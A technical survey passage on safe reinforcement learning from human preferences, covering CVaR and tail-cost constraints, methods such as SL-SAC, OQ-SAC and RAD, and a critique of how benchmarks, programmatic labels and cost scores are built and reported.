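Labels may also reflect the labellers' own caution. A person who watches a car pass very close to a cyclist will probably mark the clip down even though nothing happened, and the reward model then gives close passes in general a low score. Tung and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes people maximise an average can mistake their risk aversion for a difference in how much they value the outcomes. If the agent then maximises the CVaR of the reward model's score, it corrects for the same risk a second time.

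For example, a fast trip scores 10 if it ends well and −10 if it ends in a crash, which happens in 1% of runs. A slow trip scores 7. The labellers dislike how fast trips look and mark every one down by 1.5.

| | Fast trip, no markdown | Fast trip, marked down | Slow trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |

The agent still prefers the fast trip if only the markdown or only the CVaR is applied, but applying both makes it refuse a trip that the labellers, despite their caution, would have accepted. The comparisons don't show whether this has happened, because a low score for a close pass could reflect either fear of an accident or dislike of the manoeuvre itself.

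In the robot tests of UA-PbRL, the risky area may have been penalised twice. The program that labelled the trajectories considered both the true reward and the steps spent in the risky area, so the learned reward probably penalised that area before CVaR was applied. The version that maximised the mean still spent more than twice as long there as the full method on both tasks. The CVaR objective clearly made the robots more cautious, but there were no human labellers whose own caution could serve as a standard for how much was right.

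## Limiting rare, severe safety failures

Maximising the CVaR of reward does nothing about accidents that leave the reward unchanged, as on the short delivery route. A designer who wants fewer such accidents can put the tail of the cost in the constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d.$$

Under this limit, the fraction of runs with a cost above *d* must be smaller than α, because otherwise the worst fraction α would average more than *d*. An expected-cost limit of 25, however, allows a cost of 0 in 90% of runs and 250 in the other 10%, which makes the CVaR for the worst 10% ten times the limit.

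### Adding a threshold to the Lagrangian loop

By the general formula for CVaR, a policy meets the limit if some threshold *t* satisfies

$$t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big] \le d.$$

For a fixed *t*, this is an ordinary limit on an expected cost, except that only the excess above *t* counts and each unit of it counts 1/α times. The Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,t,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\Big(t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-t)_+\big] - d\Big).$$

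Training adjusts the policy and *t* to raise this quantity, and λ to lower it. The threshold *t* rises when more than a fraction α of runs have a cost above it and falls when fewer do, so it settles at the VaR.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a limit of 20 on the CVaR at the worst 10%, and *t* is 5. The long route never costs more than 5. The short route exceeds 5 by 35 in a tenth of runs, which contributes 10 × 0.1 × 35 = 35 to the penalty term. Leaving out constants, the short route scores 10 − 35λ and the long route scores 7, so the long route scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.086. With a penalty on expected cost, the long route never scored higher.

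The best policy takes the short route in 43% of runs, which gives a CVaR of exactly 20 and an average reward of 8.3. About 4% of runs still end in an accident with a cost of 40, twice the limit, because the constraint applies to the average cost of the worst runs, not to each run.

The excess depends on the total cost of the episode, so the agent must track the cost so far, as it does with reward when it maximises static CVaR. A designer can also replace the limit with a fixed-weight penalty on the CVaR of the cost, but this again requires choosing an exchange rate between reward and cost. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses such a penalty for a simulated mobile robot.

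### Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, enforce a CVaR limit with a distributional critic. Their method, SL-SAC, repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and store the reward and cost of each step.
2. Train a cost critic to predict any chosen quantile of the future cost after an action.
3. Estimate the CVaR of each action by averaging predictions at random levels between 1 − α and 1.
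4. Update the policy to increase the predicted reward, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus λ times the estimated CVaR.
5. Update the multiplier from the costs of recent episodes: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{recent costs}) - d)\big)$.

The "Langevin" part of SL-SAC concerns only the reward. It adds random noise to the training of several reward critics, which keeps them different from one another.

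Suppose the budget is 25, and nine of the last ten episodes cost 0 while one cost 100. The average is 10, so a multiplier based on expected cost would fall. The CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 100, so the SL-SAC multiplier would rise by 75η. However, Keswani and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main experiments. With that setting, the CVaR in this example would be the average of the worst five episodes, which is 20, so the SL-SAC multiplier would also fall.

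Step 5 sensibly uses the costs of actual episodes, so the multiplier still responds to those costs if the critic underestimates the tail. This safeguard is lost when the cost itself is learned, because the "recent costs" then come from the same cost model used in the other steps.

Steps 4 and 5 also measure cost differently. The multiplier uses the total cost of whole episodes, while the critic uses only future cost, discounted by 0.99 per step. An accident with a cost of 40 that is 200 steps ahead therefore counts as about 5. A larger λ can correct the overall scale but not a wrong ranking of actions.

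Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

With δ = 2 and α = 0.1, the error could reach 6.3, so a designer would have to enforce a limit of 18.7 to guarantee a limit of 25. Keswani and colleagues leave out this margin because calculating δ requires the true distribution. They argue that δ is small because the critic's training loss is low, but that loss compares the critic with targets that the critic partly produced.

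On ten simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25, SL-SAC's average cost was always within budget. On seven of them, it was the lowest or tied for lowest among six methods. In a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1, every method exceeded the budget. These are all average costs, so they are weak evidence about rare failures.

### When the tail can be controlled

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate the CVaR at the worst 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if this estimate is within the budget of 25. The simulators supplied the true costs, so errors in a learned cost did not affect the results.

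Five standard algorithms that limit average cost all failed this test on navigation tasks, with tail costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was constrained policy optimisation (CPO) on PointGoal1, where a small robot drives to targets among hazards. Its average cost was 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger approaches in 38 training runs:

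- pursuing reward only in states that a critic predicts to be safe
- telling the agent how much of its budget is left and penalising it once the budget is spent
- setting the multiplier from the tail of the last ten episodes
- combining such a multiplier with a quantile cost critic, as SL-SAC does

None of the 17 policies evaluated on PointGoal1 was tail-safe. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell almost to zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130. A robot that stood still would also earn no return, but it should rarely touch a fixed hazard. The policies with near-zero return were therefore worse than standing still, which suggests that training failed, not just that the task is hard.

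Finally, they compared OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost. OQ-SAC penalises the worst quarter of the predicted cost and explores actions that might combine high reward with low cost. In the four locomotion tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in which it exceeds a speed limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail cost |
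|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Ant (speed) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (speed) | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| Hopper (speed) | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

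OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three speed tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had an average cost of 20, so it would have passed an evaluation based on average cost.

The tail penalty does not explain the success on the speed tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on average cost, the policies were still tail-safe on both tasks tested, and the return on Hopper was higher, at 1,246. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on HalfCheetah when they lowered its target for average cost from 25 to 10, though only in a single run and with a return of 1,693. On the speed tasks, unlike in the two-route example, policies with a low average cost also had a small cost tail.

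Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a designer can control the tail when the policy often produces episodes with both low cost and high return. Every OQ-SAC episode they examined on HalfCheetah was within budget, compared with only 7% on PointButton1. But this explanation nearly restates the result, since a policy that exceeds the budget in 93% of episodes cannot be tail-safe. The difference is more likely due to the tasks, because the HalfCheetah robot can always slow down to obey a speed limit, whereas the PointButton1 robot must find its way through a new layout in each episode.

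They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting. Even with one hazard, the tail cost was 41. It rose to 177 with eight hazards and 397 with sixteen. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the tail cost was still 116 and the robot earned no reward.

### What a ranking of costs can support

A learned cost model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the tail average wrong. Suppose two policies have zero cost in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, policy A always has a cost of 60, while policy B has a cost of 20 half the time and 200 the other half. A model scores true costs of 0, 20, 60 and 200 as 0, 2, 5 and 6. Over the worst 10% of runs, the true average is 60 for A and 110 for B, but the model's average is 5 for A and 4 for B, so B wrongly appears safer.

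| | True mean | Learned mean | True CVaR, worst 10% | Learned CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 6 | 0.5 | 60 | 5 |
| Policy B | 11 | 0.4 | 110 | 4 |

The learned cost makes B look safer on both measures, although B's true CVaR is almost twice as high. Li and colleagues found this kind of compression at the top in costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model.

Quantiles survive such a rescaling. The run at the 95th percentile of true cost is also at the 95th percentile of learned cost, and only its score changes. If safety labels also show where the budget lies on the learned scale, the model gives the correct share of runs over budget. What a designer can enforce therefore depends on what the labels establish:

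| What the labels establish | What a designer can enforce |
|---|---|
| The order of trajectories | No quantile of cost is worse than another policy's |
| The order, and which trajectories exceed the budget | A limit on the share of runs over budget |
| Costs in known units | A limit on the mean or the CVaR |

The argument applies to the total cost of a trajectory. Rescaling the cost of each step can change the order of the totals. For example, one step that costs 3 has a lower total than two steps that cost 2 each (3 against 4), but squaring each step's cost gives it a higher total (9 against 8).

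The Bradley–Terry model also estimates how far apart costs are. As with the score of a crash, however, near-unanimous labels provide little information about these distances in the tail, where the distances matter most for a CVaR limit.

The error bound from SL-SAC shows how far the CVaR could be off when the learned costs are inaccurate. Its δ is the 2-Wasserstein distance that Li and colleagues used to compare learned and true costs. PbCRL's distance on the Goal task is 16.8, so the bound, taken at face value, allows an error of up to 53 in the CVaR at the worst 10%, compared with a budget of 20. For the plain Bradley–Terry model, whose distance is 42.7, it allows an error of up to 135.

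### Comparing whole distributions

A designer who trusts only the ranking can compare the policy with a reference policy. The policy's cost is stochastically smaller than the reference's if, for every level *c*,

$$P(C_\pi > c) \le P(C_{\text{ref}} > c).$$

Equivalently, no quantile of the policy's cost is higher than the same quantile of the reference's cost, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. It still holds after any increasing rescaling of the costs. So if a policy satisfies it on a learned cost that ranks outcomes correctly, the policy's mean and CVaR on the true cost are also no higher than the reference's, whatever the true cost's units.

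Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Neither delivery route dominates the other, because the short route costs less in 90% of runs and more in the rest.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference always takes the short route, a policy that has an accident in 10% of runs satisfies the condition. A reference that always takes the long route rules out the short route even for one trip in a thousand. The designer needs a reference that is already acceptably safe, such as a controller with a good record, but a very cautious reference leaves little room to improve the reward.

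### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses reward and cost models trained on human preferences, as Safe RLHF does. The reference is the language model before reinforcement learning.

Let $Q_\pi(q)$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ be the cost quantiles of the policy and the reference. RAD maximises reward subject to

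$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where κ is the required improvement and the weights *w* average 1. With equal weights, every quantile counts the same. With a weight of 10 on the top tenth and 0 elsewhere, only the worst 10% of answers count.

RAD calculates the integral from sample costs for both policies. Suppose the policy's costs are 1, 4 and 9, and the reference's are 3, 5 and 6. Pairing them in order gives improvements of 2 and 1 and a deterioration of 3. The deterioration counts as zero, so with equal weights the average improvement is (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

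Matching samples in order solves an optimal transport problem, in which one distribution is turned into another at the lowest total cost. Moving a sample from *x* to *y* costs $(y-x)_+$. Chittepu and colleagues add an entropy term that spreads each sample over several partners, so the result changes smoothly when the costs change. They solve the problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale the rows and columns of the matching table until they have the required totals. In the policy update, an answer receives a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed, so low-cost answers receive the most.

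The weights connect RAD to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the cost quantiles,

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_C(q)\,dq,$$

with weights that never decrease towards the high-cost end. Equal weights give the mean, and weights on the top tenth give the CVaR at the worst 10%. Chittepu and colleagues show that

$$\rho_w(C_{\text{ref}}) - \rho_w(C_\pi) = \text{weighted improvement} - \text{weighted deterioration}.$$

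If no quantile gets worse, an improvement of κ therefore lowers the risk measure by at least κ.

But RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the improvement at some quantiles and doesn't limit the deterioration at others. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 10 in every run, while the new policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 100 in the other 5%. With all the weight on the worst 10%, the improvement is 5 and the deterioration is 45. The new policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 4, although its CVaR is 50, compared with 10 for the reference.

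Except through the smoothing, small changes to a quantile that is already worse than the reference's do not affect the constraint, so the constraint does not push training to improve that quantile. Chittepu and colleagues say the deterioration typically approaches zero near convergence, but their main results give only the difference between improvement and deterioration, which doesn't show whether this happened.

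The constraint also depends on the units of the learned cost, because κ is measured in those units. Rescaling the cost can change whether an improvement reaches κ, though it would not affect true dominance. RAD therefore lacks the main advantage of dominance for costs learned from preferences.

### RAD's results on language models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with seven choices of weights and three random seeds for each. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF an equivalent limit on average cost. They used the cost model to classify answers as safe or unsafe. For an independent check, they used prompts from HarmBench, which are designed to provoke harmful answers, and had GPT-4o-mini identify the less harmful answer in each pair.

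| Method | Safe answers, by the cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| RAD, CVaR at the worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
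| RAD, power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

The versions of RAD with equal weights and VaR weights gave fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently gives more than the baselines. The versions that emphasise high costs did better. These results are weak evidence, however, because the cost model that judged the answers was also used in training.

On HarmBench, the exponential and power versions beat Safe RLHF by 8 to 10 percentage points. The CVaR version led by only 4 points, and its results varied by about 7 points between seeds. It had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. One would expect this trade-off from a tail constraint.

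RAD and Safe RLHF also use different training algorithms, so comparing versions of RAD better isolates the effect of the weights. Moving from equal weights to CVaR weights raised the share of safe answers from 92% to 97%, but the equal-weight figure varied by 5 points between seeds.

Dominating the reference model would not by itself guarantee that a policy is safe. The reference model gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, so a policy could dominate it and still give unsafe answers almost as often.

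### Tail limits for robots and vehicles

No published control method yet seems to combine preference labels, a learned cost and a constraint on the tail of that cost. PbCRL comes closest, but it limits the average learned cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* does the same in language-model training. Ni and Lai use no separate safety cost.

Replacing the average in PbCRL with CVaR would be easy to program, but the result would be hard to interpret. The dead zone raises the scores of unsafe trajectories by an amount that depends on its width, which is a training setting, so changing the width could change whether the same trajectories pass the limit.

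A limit on the share of unsafe episodes would fit the labels better. The designer can give each episode a cost of 1 if a labeller calls it unsafe and 0 otherwise, then use the ordinary Lagrangian loop with a budget of 0.1. If labellers find 14 unsafe episodes among the last 100, the loop raises λ. That estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so limiting failures that are much rarer would take far more labels.

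A limit on how often the agent fails treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike. Limiting severity as well requires a measurement in real units, such as the force of an impact, for at least some of the bad runs.

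## How test tasks, labels and violation scores are made

A simulator can count every collision and every moment of speeding. Researchers hide this count from the learner, use a program to turn it into training labels, and then use the same count to measure how safe the trained policy is. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but their results depend on what the task counts as unsafe, how the program writes the labels and how the paper calculates its score.

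### Speed limits and obstacle courses

Safety Gymnasium has two main kinds of task. In the speed-limit tasks, the policy controls the torques at a simulated robot's joints. It earns reward for forward speed, minus a penalty for large actions. Each time step above the speed limit adds 1 to the episode's cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the cost budget of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming use allows speeding for 2.5% of a full-length episode. Li and colleagues allow only 5 steps, or 0.5%.

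In the navigation tasks, a small robot called Point steers and drives toward a target. It has motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the target, plus a bonus for reaching it. A new target then appears at a random place, so a fast robot can reach many targets in one episode.

| Task | What the robot must do | What it must avoid | Budget in the PbCRL tests |
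|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a marked spot | Hazard zones, vases | 20 |
| Push | Push a box to a marked spot | Hazard zones, pillars | 35 |
| Button | Press the correct button | Hazard zones, moving objects, wrong buttons | 40 |

Li and colleagues describe the cost as 1 per collision. Tetteh and Fleming give a more precise definition, in which the simulator checks for each type of violation at every step and adds 1 for each type that is occurring. A robot that sits in a hazard zone for 30 steps therefore has a cost of 30, while a hard crash that lasts one step has a cost of 1. The cost measures how long violations last but not how much damage they would do.

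Papers also set different budgets for similar tasks. On versions of Goal, Chirra and colleagues allow a cost of 40, Tetteh and Fleming allow 25, and Li and colleagues allow 20. A policy with an average cost of 30 would be within the first budget but over the other two. Li and colleagues defend setting a separate budget for each task because, they argue, a single budget would be too loose for easy tasks or impossible to meet on hard ones. This is reasonable within one paper, but "within budget" can mean different things in different papers.

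### Recorded datasets

Many tests of offline methods use DSRL (Datasets for offline Safe RL), a collection of 38 datasets that include the true reward and cost of every step. Gong and colleagues list its contents:

| Suite | Contents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | Two robots, four activities (Goal, Push, Button, Circle) and two difficulty levels, plus five speed-limit tasks | 21 |
| BulletGym | Four agents (ball, car, drone, ant) and two activities (Circle, Run) | 8 |
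| MetaDrive | Driving on three types of road in three densities of traffic | 9 |

In these tasks, reward conflicts with safety. In the SafetyGym version of Circle, for example, the robot earns the most reward by circling as close as possible to a boundary, but incurs a cost for crossing it.

Researchers turn DSRL into a test of learning from preferences by replacing its rewards and costs with labels. Gong and colleagues draw 10,000 pairs of segments per task. The SafeMIL tests by Burnwal and colleagues use 50 trajectories known to be unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones.

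### Tasks with a noisy region

Xu and colleagues built their own tasks to test UA-PbRL, their method for avoiding uncertain rewards. These tasks have no cost function or budget. Each map has a marked region where the simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the robot's movements.

In Risky PointMaze, a ball has up to 600 steps to reach a goal in a maze, by a short path through the noise or a longer one around it. In the other two tasks, a three-segment swimming robot (Swimmer) and a four-legged robot (Ant) cross open ground. The reward at each step is the negative distance to the target plus a small bonus for speed.

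| | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Start and target | (1, 1) to (5, 5) | (2, 2) to (8, 8) |
| Noisy region | Centre (3, 3), radius 1 | Centre (5, 5), radius 2 |
| Maximum steps | 1,000 | 400 |

The episode ends when the robot is within 1 unit of the target. On a straight path, 43% of the length lies in the noisy region for Swimmer and 53% for Ant. The shortest path that avoids the region is only about 8% longer for Swimmer and 13% longer for Ant.

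The only danger is the noise, which can push a robot off course and lower its reward. Nothing in the region causes damage or injury.

### Labels written by a program

Li and colleagues label robot trajectories with a program that uses only the true cost and the budget. Gong and colleagues use the true reward for preferences and the true cost for safety labels.

Such labels contain no mistakes. The program always distinguishes an episode with 21 collisions from one with 20. A person might miss a collision, lose concentration after two hundred clips or become stricter during the session, and two people might apply different standards.

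Perfectly consistent labels also carry less information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose the worse option indicates how far apart the two options' scores are. The program never chooses the worse option, so its labels show only which one scores higher. This may explain part of the compression that Li and colleagues found in learned costs. Human labels might reduce that compression, but not for accidents so serious that everyone agrees about them.

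Researchers can add errors to the labels by flipping some at random, but people's errors follow patterns. Suppose one labeller tolerates 15 collisions per episode and another tolerates 25. They disagree about every episode with 16 to 25 collisions and agree about all the others. Random flips would also mark some episodes with no collisions as unsafe and some with far more than 25 as safe. With enough labels, a model can average out random flips. But if the stricter labeller labels most of the episodes, the learned limit will be stricter, no matter how many labels there are.

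A program may also measure progress differently from a person. In PreSa, Gong and colleagues assume that people prefer the segment whose actions come closer to the best policy. Measuring that closeness requires knowing the best policy, so the program compares total rewards instead. Gong and colleagues argue that both measures lead to the same best policy, especially when the task gives reward at every step. The two measures can still rank a pair of segments differently.

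In the Ant task, for example, a robot that walks from a distance of 8 to a distance of 5 over 100 steps earns a total reward of about −650. One that stands still at a distance of 3 earns −300, so a program that compares total rewards ranks it higher. A person asked which robot is doing better would surely choose the walking one. The problem is smaller in tasks such as Goal, where the reward at each step is the progress made.

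Xu and colleagues deliberately make their labels favour risk. In PointMaze, a trajectory from a policy that crosses the noisy region has an expected probability of 0.6 of being preferred to one from a policy that avoids it. For Ant and Swimmer, the program labels the segment with the higher true reward as preferred if the two rewards differ by more than 10, and otherwise the segment with more steps in the noisy region. This tie-break makes the region more attractive, so the earlier suggestion that the labels penalised it before CVaR did is wrong. The tie-break probably decides few labels, because a reward difference of 10 over 100 steps is a difference of only about 0.1 in average distance from the target.

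Some tests use human judgments. Xu and colleagues also ran UA-PbRL on public human preferences for four simulated tasks. Gong and colleagues collected labels for two driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. They asked for preferences and safety labels in separate sessions so that one answer would not influence the other. These tasks had no defined true cost, so people also judged the trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each run. Each method had about 30 runs per task, so if 80% were judged safe, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points.

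### From an episode budget to a segment label

A budget applies to a whole episode, but PreSa needs a safety label for each short segment. Gong and colleagues scale the budget by length:

$$\text{segment budget} = \text{episode budget} \times \frac{\text{segment length}}{\text{maximum episode length}}.$$

If the budget for a 1,000-step episode is 20, the budget for a 64-step segment is 1.28. Costs in these tasks are usually whole numbers, so a segment with one violation is safe and a segment with two is unsafe.

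With this rounding, quite different budgets produce the same labels. Every whole-number budget from 16 to 31 gives a segment budget of at least 1 and less than 2, so a segment with one violation is still labelled safe. A method that learns only from these labels cannot distinguish a budget of 16 from one of 31. With a budget of 15 or less, a single violation makes a segment unsafe.

Gong and colleagues note that a policy that meets the segment budgets also meets the episode budget. This is correct if every segment is within its limit, because the segment budgets add up to the episode budget. But an episode can meet its budget even if some of its segments exceed theirs. If a robot has ten violations in a row and none in the rest of the episode, it uses only half of its budget of 20, but the segment with the violations has a cost of 10 against a limit of 1.28. Violations tend to occur in clusters,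 so this will happen often. The labels are then stricter than the budget that the researchers use to score the policy.

### What the scores measure

The most common score is the mean cost per episode, which researchers compare with the budget. Suppose three policies each run for 100 test episodes with a budget of 25:

| Policy | Episode costs | Mean cost | Mean cost ÷ budget | Episodes within budget | CVaR, worst 10 episodes |
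|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 90 episodes, 150 in 10 | 19.5 | 0.78 | 90% | 150 |
| B | 24 in every episode | 24 | 0.96 | 100% | 24 |
| C | 20 in 60 episodes, 35 in 40 | 26 | 1.04 | 60% | 35 |

Policy A has the lowest mean cost and easily passes on the mean, but its ten worst episodes average six times the budget. Policy C narrowly fails on the mean, although its worst episodes cost less than a quarter as much as A's. Only policy B passes on both the mean and the tail.

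The fourth column is the normalised cost in DSRL, where values up to 1 count as safe. Normalising makes tasks with different budgets easier to compare, but it can hide how safety depends on the budget. Gong and colleagues test each method with three budgets per task and report one overall cost. If a policy has a cost of 15 regardless of the budget, its normalised costs for budgets of 10, 20 and 40 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe even though the policy exceeds the strictest budget.

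Burnwal and colleagues define normalised cost differently, as the policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs, so the target is 0. Suppose the budget is 20, the reference policy's cost is 28 and the new policy's cost is 30. The DSRL score is 1.5, a clear failure. Burnwal and colleagues' score is 2, which suggests that the new policy is almost as safe as the reference but does not show that both exceed the budget.

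The share of safe policies is the fraction of trained policies with a normalised cost of at most 1. It does not reflect the size of each violation, whereas an average can depend heavily on one bad result. For example, a method with normalised costs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 5 on four tasks is safe on 75% of them and has an average of 1.9. A method with a cost of 1.1 on every task is safe on none of them but has a lower average, so the two scores rank these methods in opposite orders. The share of safe policies also differs from the share of safe episodes, since policy A in the table counts as one safe policy despite its ten bad episodes.

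For the noisy-region tasks, Xu and colleagues count each time step the robot spends in the region as a violation. This measures exposure to danger, whether or not anything goes wrong. A robot that crosses quickly has fewer violations than one that crosses slowly along the same path. Because there is no limit to compare the count with, it can show that one method spends less time in the region than another, but not that either is safe enough.

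### Measuring the tail in 100 episodes

Like Tetteh and Fleming, Xu and colleagues estimate the CVaR from the worst 10 of 100 test episodes. Burnwal and colleagues average the worst 20% of their runs, which gives a lower figure. On that measure, policy A would score 77.5 instead of 150.

Xu and colleagues report this average for both reward and violations, but the ten episodes used for each may differ. For example, a robot may cross the noisy region without trouble and finish with a high reward, so the episode could be among the worst for violations and among the best for reward.

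A hundred test episodes are too few to detect very rare accidents reliably. Suppose a policy has a safety cost of 500 in 1% of episodes and 10 in the rest. Its true CVaR at the worst 10% is 59, more than twice the budget of 25. But there is a 37% chance that no accident occurs in the 100 episodes, in which case the estimate is 10 and the policy passes. Testing several training runs helps only if researchers also look at the worst results, because averaging the runs can hide a failure.

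Tetteh and Fleming train policies that choose actions partly at random, but test each policy with its average action in every state. This removes one source of variation from the results. However, some policies meet a constraint only by mixing two kinds of behaviour, and the average action may produce neither.

### Violations during training

All these scores describe the policy after training, so they leave out violations during training, which would cause real damage on a physical robot. Suppose an agent averages 50 collisions per episode for its first 1,000 training episodes and 20 for the next 4,000. It has 130,000 collisions during training and a final score of 20. An agent that averages 20 throughout the same number of episodes has the same final score but 100,000 collisions.

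Li and colleagues plot the true cost over the course of training, which shows roughly when each method comes within budget, but their main results compare policies at the end of training. The plots also leave out the violations that occurred while another agent, trained on the true cost, produced the trajectories used to pre-train the cost model.

An offline method causes no violations during training because it learns from recordings and doesn't act. But making those recordings often involved driving too fast or hitting obstacles. In existing logs, this harm has already happened. If a company has to collect unsafe examples specifically for training, it should count the resulting harm when evaluating the method.

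### When scarce labels and danger coincide

In the noisy-region tasks, as in the grid world that Xu and colleagues used, the dangerous behaviour is also scarce in the comparisons. This scarcity is a confound, a second factor that changes together with the one under study.

The recordings come from policies that tend to cross the noisy region and policies that tend to avoid it. Each policy supplies 30 trajectories in PointMaze and 100 in Ant and Swimmer, and the program picks trajectories uniformly for comparison. The two kinds of policy therefore receive about the same number of comparisons, but the comparisons for policies that tend to cross the region cover more varied paths because of the noise.

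For example, suppose segments from each route appear 1,000 times in the comparisons. The calm route produces 10 distinct segments, so each appears 100 times. Noise on the other route produces 250 distinct segments, so each appears only four times. The agent now has two reasons to stay out of the noisy region, and its behaviour doesn't show which one mattered.

In continuous tasks, hardly any two segments are identical, so counting repetitions does not work. Xu and colleagues give counts only for their grid worlds and argue that a neural network will treat similar segments as repeated evidence. This is plausible, but it does not show how scarce the labels were in the noisy regions of PointMaze, Ant and Swimmer.

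The noise could also keep the agent out of the region even if the agent knew the reward function exactly. The noise makes some crossings go worse than others, and UA-PbRL's critic learns this from the recorded movements. An agent that maximises CVaR would then avoid the region.

A better test would vary danger and the number of comparisons separately. A maze could have four corridors that are equally long and lead to the same goal:

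| | Many comparisons | Few comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Calm corridor | No reason to avoid it | Only scarce labels |
| Noisy corridor | Only danger | Scarce labels and danger |

The existing tests compare only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

Researchers would need to count comparisons by area of the map rather than by trajectory, and add pairs from the noisy corridor until it had as many labels per area as the calm one. They would also need to keep the number of recorded movements equal in all four corridors. Otherwise, the critic's penalty on unfamiliar actions could make the agent avoid a corridor for a third reason.

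The agent would then choose between one of these corridors and a longer route that is calm and well labelled. An agent that avoids only scarce labels would use the noisy corridor, which has many comparisons, but would take the longer route rather than the calm corridor, which has few. An agent that avoids only danger would use the calm corridor but take the longer route rather than the noisy one. Researchers could also add comparisons to the noisy corridor in stages. If the agent starts using the corridor after enough are added, it had been avoiding it because labels were scarce.

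## What the comparisons found

The separate experiments on PbCRL, PreSa and UA-PbRL do not compare these methods with each other. The results can show whether a method is safer than the baselines its designers chose, and how much reward it gives up.

### Learning a cost limit in a simulator

Li and colleagues trained every agent five times on six Safety Gymnasium tasks. All the agents received the true reward, so only the safety limit had to be learned from labels. The oracle also received the true cost. Each cell gives the average return, then the average true cost per episode.

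| Task (budget) | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 23.5 / 20.7 |
| Push (35) | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.8 / 36.2 |
| Button (40) | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 38.3 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 | 2,619 / 4.8 |
| Walker2d (5) | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 | 3,057 / 4.9 |
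| Humanoid (5) | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 | 5,876 / 5.0 |

PbCRL's average cost is within budget on all six tasks. The plain Bradley–Terry model exceeds the budget on five. RLSF never exceeds it, but its reward is very low on the three navigation tasks.

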